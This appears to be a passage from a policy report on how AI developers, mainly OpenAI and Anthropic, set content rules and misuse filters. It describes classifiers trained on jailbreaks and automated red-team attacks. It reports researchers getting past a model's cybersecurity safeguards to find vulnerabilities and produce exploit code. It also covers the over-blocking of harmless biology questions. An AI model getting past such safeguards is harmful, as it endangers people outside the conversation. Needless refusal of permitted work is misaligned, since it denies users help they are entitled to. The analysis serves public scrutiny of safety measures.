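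OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed it in January, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting as summarised by The Decoder. Members expected erotica to encourage emotional dependency and thought that minors would gain access to it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI vice president, also opposed the plan and later lost her job. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI attributed her dismissal to a sex discrimination allegation, which she denies.

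The main practical obstacle was the age check, which wrongly classified about 12% of minors as adults. Keegan also took this figure from the Journal in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder noted that, with around 100 million under-age users a week, the error could have let millions of teenagers reach erotic content. Twelve percent of that group is about 12 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times, gave an error rate of about 10% for users in general. The two figures may measure different things, since the second does not separate minors classified as adults from adults classified as minors.

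OpenAI could let fewer minors through by treating more doubtful cases as under 18, but it would then misclassify more adults. After the age check went live in January 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were already complaining about being put in teen mode and did not want to give up their privacy to get out of it.

Engineers had trained ChatGPT's models to avoid sexual material and found it hard to reverse that training selectively. According to The Next Web, models trained on sexual data also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

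OpenAI had told its advisers in January that it would proceed despite their vote, so their objection alone did not stop the plan. Investors may have had more influence. Some asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and Thubron connects their concern to the scandal over Grok, which had produced undressed images of real people, including minors. OpenAI was also dropping other consumer projects to concentrate on business software. Because there were both commercial and safety reasons to stop the plan, it is hard to tell whether the safety concerns would have stopped it on their own.

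As far as public reports show, the plan has not been revived. On 6 September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

### Adult freedom and the evidence of harm

One argument for looser limits is that the dangers affect few people. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. A cautious tone for everyone therefore mostly affects people who do not need it. When critics attacked the erotica plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The adult mode would also have been optional, and it was meant to allow franker talk about medicine and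 relationships as well as sex.

Some users also benefit from these conversations. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users who found their relationships with the chatbot rewarding and felt better for them. In 2023, The Decoder quoted a Replika user who had been able to explore their sexuality without the pressure of another person's reactions, and who said that losing this had badly affected their mental health. Such accounts can't show how common the benefit is, but they are a reason to take the demand seriously.

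OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If the October estimates still held, about 1.35 million of them had conversations each week that indicated suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused their difficulties.

By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, and another suit alleges that it turned from a man's confidante into a "suicide coach". A California court has combined a number of mental health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related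 work* (2026). OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge. The claims remain allegations, but the company has listed them among the top risks to its business.

Age checks would address only part of this. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* pointed out that the accusations against ChatGPT involved adults as well as teenagers. An adult in a manic episode can pass an age check, and may be among the least able to judge whether a warmer chatbot is good for them. Treating adults as adults is therefore a more convincing reason to let users turn on erotic fiction than to relax, for all users, how ChatGPT responds to distress.

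Users' testimony doesn't settle the matter, because the same words can support either side. In one #keep4o post in Lai's study, a user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression and calls the model "my everything". That could describe effective support or the exclusive attachment that OpenAI now trains its models to discourage.

Taking the chatbot away can also hurt people. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* also summarises a preprint by Do and colleagues, who studied what Reddit communities wrote after 30 disruptions to AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose immediately, and several reactions were worse where users had little support during the transition. This counts against sudden changes like Replika's more than against the restrictions themselves. A developer may be able to keep a restriction and do less harm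 by giving notice and helping users with the transition.

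## Filters on biology and cybersecurity requests

Help with a pathogen or a cyberattack endangers people outside the conversation, whereas a warmer or more erotic chatbot mostly affects the person who talks to it. Nearly everyone who complains about a biology or cybersecurity filter is therefore someone it has blocked. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict filters on both subjects. Users objected at once, and by November the company had announced five changes to the filters.

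### How the filter and the fallback work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Flagged traffic goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. The classifier therefore processes only part of the traffic, but it can't catch what the probe misses.

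To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then kept adding new attacks written by automated red teamers, AI systems that search for weaknesses. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own apps, the app reruns it on an older Opus model in the same conversation. The app shows a notice of the switch, labels the answer with the model's name, and continues the conversation on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files, web pages and memory, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Switching back to Fable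 may not help, since the request that triggered the filter is still in the conversation. Third-party software that calls the model through the API gets no fallback unless its developer has set one up.

When a filter blocks a question by mistake, a fallback does less harm than a refusal, because someone asking about a blood test still gets an answer from a capable model. By August, the fallback for biology questions was the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users whose questions Fable still blocked could get better answers than in June.

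Users may still have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. When the biology filter stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for it whether or not it was harmless, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filter. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, and it says false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in biology.

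### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a gene-therapy virus's outer shell. Models in Fable 5's tier beat sophisticated models built for protein work, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

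Legitimate and dangerous work overlap in much of biology. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. Anthropic used both examples to explain why a filter can't easily separate legitimate requests from dangerous ones. It also reported that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere.

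Anthropic could have held Fable back for weeks or months until it had a more precise filter. It chose to launch immediately and send almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8, so that people who wanted Fable for other work could use it. The company may also have had commercial reasons to hurry. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

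According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to a biologist's experience, since almost any session about their work would have triggered the filter.

The broad filter was a precaution, not a response to anything Fable 5 had done. Anthropic also promised on the first day to reduce false positives, so later complaints pushed it toward a change it had already announced, much as complaints had pushed Microsoft to raise Bing Chat's limits.

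Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that cybersecurity experts had warned the guardrails might not be sufficient. Anthropic's bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first trial.

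### The complaints of June and July

Users began to object within hours of the launch. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash from AI researchers against the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay published that month, argued that Anthropic's public warnings about biological risk could lead to harsh regulation and hold back new treatments. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

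The angriest complaints concerned the hidden limits on AI development. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage". Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible on 10 June, the day after the launch.

The change risked more false positives, so this complaint did not simply loosen the filter. Any increase may not have lasted, because by September Anthropic counted its AI development filter among those with the lowest false positive rates, but gave no figures.

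US government export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It classed what Fable 5 had done as routine defensive work that its filter had been blocking only as part of the safety margin.

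Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's assessment was right, users gave up some convenience for little extra safety. But the company had a strong incentive to play down the report, because it wanted its model back on sale. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

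Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) described a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had announced no change to the biology filter. NDTV Profit reported that users posted screenshots of blocked questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, and that some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. One doctor gave up on the model after it declined to list the top unanswered questions in cancer research.

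Some users accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening Fable 5 after the government lifted its order. They were probably wrong about biology questions, because Anthropic had blocked almost all of those since launch. It had tightened only the cybersecurity filter.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. A blocked question about butterflies is easy to ridicule because anyone can see that it is harmless. A virologist with an equally honest question has a harder time showing that the block was a mistake, since few people who see a screenshot can judge whether the answer would be dangerous. Public complaints therefore put more pressure on a company to allow school biology than to allow professional research.

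### Rewriting the biology filter

Anthropic spent several weeks on a new version of the biology classifier. It describes the work in five steps.

1. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from guarded content, and added detailed exceptions for harmless uses.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. The announcement does not name them.
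3. It prepared new training data based on the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new version allowed more harmless requests and still generally blocked dangerous ones.

Anthropic introduced the new classifier in its own products on 6 August and announced it in a post dated 7 August. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it later, so for a time the same question could get through on one service and be blocked on another.

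Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and doctors and nurses could use it for more clinical tasks. It still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. People whose schoolbook questions had been blocked had largely got what they wanted, but professional researchers had not.

Anthropic said the update made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, and narrowed the safety margin to let more harmless requests through. If the classifier can now recognise dangerous requests that look almost innocent, the narrower margin does not reduce safety, but Anthropic published no figures showing that it can.

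Anthropic has also described the 85% fall in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September it made the narrower claim that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old filter had caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 for elementary or medical questions and 100 for research. An 85% cut in the first group alone would leave 135 of those and all 100 of the others, a fall of 76.5% overall. Both claims can be accurate only if nearly all the fallbacks came from elementary and medical questions, or if the filter also began to let through a good deal of research.

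### Allowing more and making fewer mistakes

Anthropic presented Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, partly as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Some customers had been preparing to leave. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the blocks (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

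Fable 5.1 makes 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, partly because a rule change allows every user to search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own software's source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

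This distinction is sensible but imperfect, because attackers can read open-source code too. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in such code, but its filter should stop it from writing exploits. Anthropic had already allowed such searches on Opus 5, a less capable model.

The rule change also partly reversed the July tightening. The government had acted on a report that Fable 5 would find software vulnerabilities, and less than three months later Anthropic was letting the public use the model for much the same purpose. The September rules still prohibited the kind of exploit code that appeared in the report.

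The system card gives separate evidence that mistakes fell too. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as writing secure code or repairing a known flaw. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, although it still blocked more than Opus 5. Anthropic had deliberately given the more capable model a wider safety margin. Anthropic did not say how much of the 60% came from fewer mistakes and how much from the new rule.

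Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic put the overall fall at about 55%. If these two subjects accounted for all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, since (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 40%) = 55%.

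Multiplied together, the successive cuts would leave Fable 5.2 with about 16% of Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks and 9% of the biology blocks Fable 5 had at launch. The real figures may differ a good deal, because Anthropic measured the first cybersecurity cut in Claude Code and the second across three products.

### What Anthropic published about dangerous requests

Anthropic reported how each change affected harmless requests more consistently than how it affected dangerous ones.

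| Change in 2026 | Harmless requests | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| June: limits on AI development become visible | Possibly more blocked | No figure |
| 1 July: stricter cybersecurity filter | More blocked in routine coding; no figure | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked |
| 6 August: new biology filter | About 85% fewer fallbacks | "Generally" still blocked; no figure |
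| 1 September: Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter | About 60% fewer interventions, partly through new rules | Top marks on a test of harmful requests; about as hard to jailbreak as before |
| 9 November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Described as equally robust |

The evidence is best for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic tested it on examples from every category of cyber activity the company considers harmful, and the filter got the highest possible score. It was about as hard for an automated attacker to get past as Fable 5's filter, and two outside firms hired by Anthropic found no universal jailbreak.

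These results make a large loss of protection unlikely, but a test on which a filter gets full marks can't reveal a small decline. Anthropic's current rules also define which examples count as harmful, so letting through a request that the company has decided to allow can't count as a miss.

The largest cut in blocks came in biology, the subject where outsiders can check the least. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had let outside parties examine the model for other dangers. The critique concerns what the model can do, not how well the filter works.

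The filter may also matter more than it did in June, because the model behind Fable 5.1 appears slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to answer questions about biological weapons. Without its extra safeguards, it did worse than Mythos 5 in long test conversations on the subject. Anthropic reports that the additional filters helped close the gap.

### Earlier filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers of 2025 mainly to stop help with weapons. Their successor cut refusals of harmless queries by 87%, almost the same reduction as in Fable 5's biology fallbacks. Anthropic published the refusal rates before and after the classifier change, along with the results of attacks on the new system, but for Fable 5's biology filter it gave only the percentage reduction, not the starting rate.

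Blocking requests accurately was also easier for the older classifiers. They covered only biological weapons, and few ordinary users ask anything close to a question about those. Fable 5's filter covered nearly all of biology, and much of the August improvement came from unblocking subjects that the older classifiers did not cover. An 85% cut from such a broad starting point is a smaller technical achievement than an 87% cut from a rate that was already low, but it may have helped far more people.

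OpenAI's cybersecurity fallback also catches some legitimate work. The company reports lower refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra, but it measured them without the separate filters, so they can't show whether the fallback now makes fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's rules for Fable depend mainly on the request, while OpenAI also makes Astra stricter for accounts it has flagged. Flagging accounts can spare most users from a strict filter, but it works only if the company identifies the right ones. A user flagged by mistake may get refusals that nobody else can reproduce.

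### Access for vetted users

A more accurate classifier does little for a virologist whose work involves dangerous pathogens, because a filter that works as intended will still block their requests. Trusted access lets such users through without loosening the filter for everyone else. Anthropic exempted some users from its earlier weapons classifiers after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and had good information security.

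Vetting helps because requests from vetted users are less likely to be dangerous. As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 virology questions from the public is dangerous, but only one in 1,000,000 from vetted laboratories. For every dangerous question it stops, a filter that blocks all virology questions also blocks 9,999 harmless ones from the public, or 999,999 from the laboratories. The same filter can therefore be reasonable for anonymous users but too strict for a known research group.

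Anthropic began with cybersecurity, giving Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure companies in April 2026 under Project Glasswing. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. When it launched Fable 5, it promised biologists similar access within weeks. Their version would have no biology or chemistry filters but would keep its cybersecurity filters, so that laboratories would not also get help with hacking.

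The biologists waited longer than that. By 1 September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, but it still described wider enrolment as coming soon. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists and security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams could also seek fewer restrictions on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

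Mythos users generally have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This gives Anthropic some chance of noticing if a vetted user's account is stolen or misused by a dishonest employee. Some companies object to the data retention, so Anthropic is building a system that runs the same checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Anthropic also offers some of the model's abilities through a narrower product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Companies on its Enterprise plan can use it even if they have not joined the cybersecurity programme. Claude Security scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have fixed them, so they get much of the defensive benefit without unrestricted use of the model.

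Vetting favours people who belong to an established organisation. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign institute may have an equally good reason to ask but much less chance of approval. Vetting also doesn't help someone who just wants to know about caterpillars, because they won't fill in an application for that.

Trusted access may also weaken the pressure to loosen the public filter. Professional biologists and security researchers can explain precisely what a filter gets wrong, and journalists and the company take their complaints seriously. Once these professionals have their own version, the remaining public users are less likely to notice or object when Fable sends a virology question to Opus.

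## Whether looser content rules predict weaker safeguards against catastrophic misuse

A developer that relaxes its rules on offensive, sexual or political content might be more likely than other developers to later relax its safeguards against weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developer can no longer stop or correct. This could be true even though most users who want franker talk about sex or politics have no interest in nerve agents.

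Testing whether looser content rules predict weaker safeguards requires comparing companies that loosened their rules with companies that did not. If nearly every company weakens a safeguard in the same year, finding that the companies that had allowed erotica did so too is not evidence of a link. Looser rules could also predict weaker safeguards without causing them, since a reckless company may neglect both. In that case, looser rules would be a useful warning sign, but tightening them would not strengthen the safeguards.

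Developers' safeguards against catastrophic misuse include the training and filters that stop a deployed chatbot from helping with an attack, and written commitments about when they will test a model, add protection or stop developing it. Users run into the filters but may never hear of the commitments.

### How one loosening could lead to another

A developer usually trains a chatbot on many kinds of request at once. If it rewards the model for refusing less, and the training examples don't distinguish requests for erotica from requests about explosives, the model may become more likely to answer both. The OR-Bench correlation between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts is consistent with this. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was permissive about sex and deception and still answered very few harmful prompts about self-harm, so a developer can loosen restrictions on some subjects without loosening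 them on all.

Managers may also have targets for refusal rates. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 requests a day: 700 about sex, 250 about biology and 50 about hacking. A manager who has to halve the total can do it by relaxing the rules on sex alone, which leaves 200 refusals there. If the next target is to halve the remaining 500, the manager must cut at least 50 refusals from biology or hacking, even after eliminating all those about sex. Some of the biology refusals may be mistakes that a better classifier would remove. Once those are gone, the manager can only meet a lower target by allowing dangerous requests that the chatbot used to refuse.

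Looser content rules could also weaken safeguards against catastrophic misuse by setting a precedent, though this is a weaker link. After a company has argued that adults should decide for themselves, users can repeat the argument when the company refuses something else. But the argument applies poorly to weapons, because the people they endanger haven't agreed to the risk.

Competition could loosen both content rules and safeguards against catastrophic misuse without one change causing the other. A company that loses users to a rival with looser content rules has a reason to allow more erotica. If it also loses biologists to a rival whose filter blocks fewer biology questions, it has a reason to relax its own filter. An observer who saw one change follow the other might wrongly conclude that the first had led to the second.

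### Why the safeguards might hold

A separate classifier can stay strict while the model becomes more permissive. For example, Anthropic could let Claude write erotica without changing the threshold of its biology filter. Content rules and misuse safeguards can even change in opposite directions in the same release. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic told the model to refuse song lyrics but allowed it to search source code for vulnerabilities.

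Written thresholds are a second barrier between looser content rules and weaker safeguards against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI treats a model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, the company has to apply the corresponding safeguards. This threshold does not depend on whether ChatGPT may write sex scenes.

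In December 2025, OpenAI was loosening one set of restrictions while preparing to tighten another, on cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on 10 December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI was still planning its adult mode when the article appeared, and on 11 December it removed the router for free users.

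GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the first general-purpose model to have safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In May, OpenAI extended High safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity to one of its faster models for the first time (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). These additions don't prove that ChatGPT became safer overall. A more capable model can do more damage when a safeguard fails, so some of the new protection only offset the added danger.

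Relaxing the rules on harmless subjects, such as romance novels, could also free a company's safety staff to work on dangerous ones, such as pathogens. This is only a plausible guess, because no company has published figures on how its safety staff divide their time. The safe completions that Yuan and colleagues tested are better evidence that a chatbot can refuse fewer requests without becoming less safe.

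### What happened inside GPT-5

If all refusals came from one general tendency, a model that became laxer about offensive or sexual material should also become laxer about crime. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides data to check this, comparing GPT-5's fast model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations in several categories.

The fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. It did significantly better on advice about violent and non-violent illegal acts, an improvement OpenAI attributed to safe completions. It did worse in three other categories, but OpenAI attributed those differences to chance. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual answers and judged the violations to be low in severity.

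The results count against the training route, with two reservations. OpenAI had not decided to allow more hate speech and promised to correct the decline, so the change in behaviour was accidental and did not come from a relaxed rule. The questions about illegal acts also did not test whether the model would help with biological weapons, which OpenAI assesses separately.

Three months later the pattern was similar but less marked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Thinking was slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, but resisted known jailbreaks about as well. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk in biology and chemistry and kept the corresponding safeguards, but the addendum gives no test results for them.

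### The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". ChatGPT had explained the steps simply enough for a high school student to follow.

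The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also relays the Journal's claim that executives told staff the models should not say "no" too often, because refusals could block health researchers. According to the Journal, OpenAI had also rated GPT-5 internally as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

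OpenAI told the Journal most of the requests concerned poisons. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It had banned the users involved but had not told the authorities, which the law did not require. The company says it refers cases to the police when it judges the danger credible. As Pearl reports them, these replies do not address the lowered rating or the instruction to refuse less.

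If the Journal's sources are right, the instruction is good evidence that a safeguard against catastrophic misuse came under pressure. But it does little to show that looser content rules lead to weaker safeguards, because the executives' stated concern was biology from the start. They wanted ChatGPT to be more useful to health researchers, who would have complained about biology refusals whatever the rules on erotica were. It is also unclear whether the instruction meant that staff should make fewer mistakes or accept more risk.

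The lowered rating is harder to interpret, because it can't establish on its own that protection fell. At launch, OpenAI had publicly treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice enough help to meet that threshold. By 12 November it was treating GPT-5.1 the same way. Its staff may have lowered an internal estimate of the danger while the company kept its public precaution, in which case users would have met the same safeguards as before. Or OpenAI may have relaxed something during the autumn that its system cards don't describe.

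The number of users can't settle the question either. Even 999 people would be fewer than one in 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, but OpenAI can count only the people it caught, so the true number may be higher. In this area, a few successful requests could also matter more than the average. The Decoder adds that it is still unclear whether chatbots create new dangers or mostly make existing information easier to find.

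### Two weakened commitments

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, about two months after it relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content. One new clause allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

That condition depends on a rival's release and does not mention users or their complaints about ChatGPT. Users may still matter indirectly, because a less restricted rival is a greater commercial threat if customers are willing to switch to it. Even if no customers left, a rival's release could make ChatGPT's safeguards less effective at preventing harm, if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

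The same revision ended OpenAI's pre-release testing of models for persuasion and manipulation, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Of OpenAI's changes, this one comes closest to what the claim predicts, because the company relaxed its content rules and then dropped a test for a danger that includes mass political manipulation. But users can't see pre-release tests, and nothing suggests that they asked OpenAI to drop this one. The two changes also came only two months apart, which is a short time for one to lead to the other, so the same thinking inside the company may well have produced both.

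Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

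Subscribers had little reason to press for this change, because the old pledge limited what Anthropic could develop, not what Claude would answer. The reference to competitors suggests that competition was a more likely motive. Customers' demand for better models is part of that competition, since Anthropic depends on them for revenue, but wanting a better model is different from complaining about refusals.

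Anthropic's next steps also fit the claim badly. Less than four months after it weakened its pledge, it released Fable 5 with unusually strict filters, which it later loosened, partly in response to complaints. Anthropic had not first announced anything like OpenAI's move to allow erotica, so someone watching its rules on sexual or offensive content would have had no warning of either change.

A written threshold also needs people to apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If the same managers are also responsible for everyday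 refusals, they may find it harder to protect dangerous subjects from a general target for reducing refusals. But they may also be better able to tell which refusals matter. There is no public evidence yet for either effect.

### Five developers compared

The newest independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute asked a panel of experts to assess nine companies in six areas, and it publishes the results partly to put reputational pressure on the companies. The table lists the overall results for five of them alongside what each has allowed its chatbots to do.

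| Developer | Record on content | Overall result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very few refusals of harmless requests by 2026; new limits on song lyrics | 1st, C+ (2.66 out of 4) |
| OpenAI | Some written erotica from February 2025; adult mode shelved in March 2026 | 2nd, C (2.28) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro far stricter than 1.0 in 2024; users reported stricter filters again in August 2026 | 3rd, C (2.01) |
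| Meta | Llama 3.1 answered over two-thirds of harmful sexual prompts in 2024 | 4th |
| xAI | A sexualised character; undressed images of real people | 7th, F |

The scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), which warns that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. They combine technical assessment with governance and transparency, so a company can raise its score by being more transparent without changing its filters.

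At first sight, the table supports the claim. Suppose the five companies, from strictest to loosest on content, are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The index puts them in the same order, except that Google and OpenAI are swapped. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. This gives 1 − (6 × 2)/120, or 0.9. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

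But the content order is a rough judgement, and with only five companies, a small change to it weakens the result. Google is arguably stricter than Anthropic. Ranking Google first lowers the correlation to 0.7, and chance would produce a match that close about 12% of the time.

The index may also count some of the same behaviour twice. Its reviewers consider current harms as well as catastrophic ones, so a scandal over undressed images could directly lower xAI's safety grade. Looser content rules would then appear to predict weaker safeguards even if xAI's protection against weapons had not changed. A fairer test would use only the grades for protection against catastrophic misuse. On risk assessment alone, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first, ahead of Anthropic, because of its broader set of tests and more varied work with outside testers.

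Changes over time bear more directly on the claim, and they are mixed. xAI fell from 4th place to 7th after adding sexual features to Grok. Meta, which had released a much looser model in 2024, rose from 6th to 4th. Mistral, whose 2023 model was deliberately unmoderated, came last. A company's rank can also change because of what other companies did, so Meta's rise doesn't prove that its safeguards improved.

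Companies' records on commitments to pause development vary too little to test the claim. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments. These four treat sexual and offensive content quite differently, so their content rules can't explain why they all did the same thing. All four also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Competition better explains changes that both strict and permissive companies made. xAI is not listed among those that weakened a pause commitment, but its failing grade gives no reason to think its safeguards are stronger.

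The available record therefore gives limited support to the claim that looser content rules predict weaker safeguards. The most permissive companies, such as xAI and Mistral, do badly on independent ratings, perhaps because they give safety of every kind a low priority. Among the other companies, looser content rules do little to predict changes in safeguards. OpenAI tightened several safeguards while it was planning to allow erotica, and Anthropic weakened a pledge and later loosened its filters without any such plan.

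### Evidence that would settle the question

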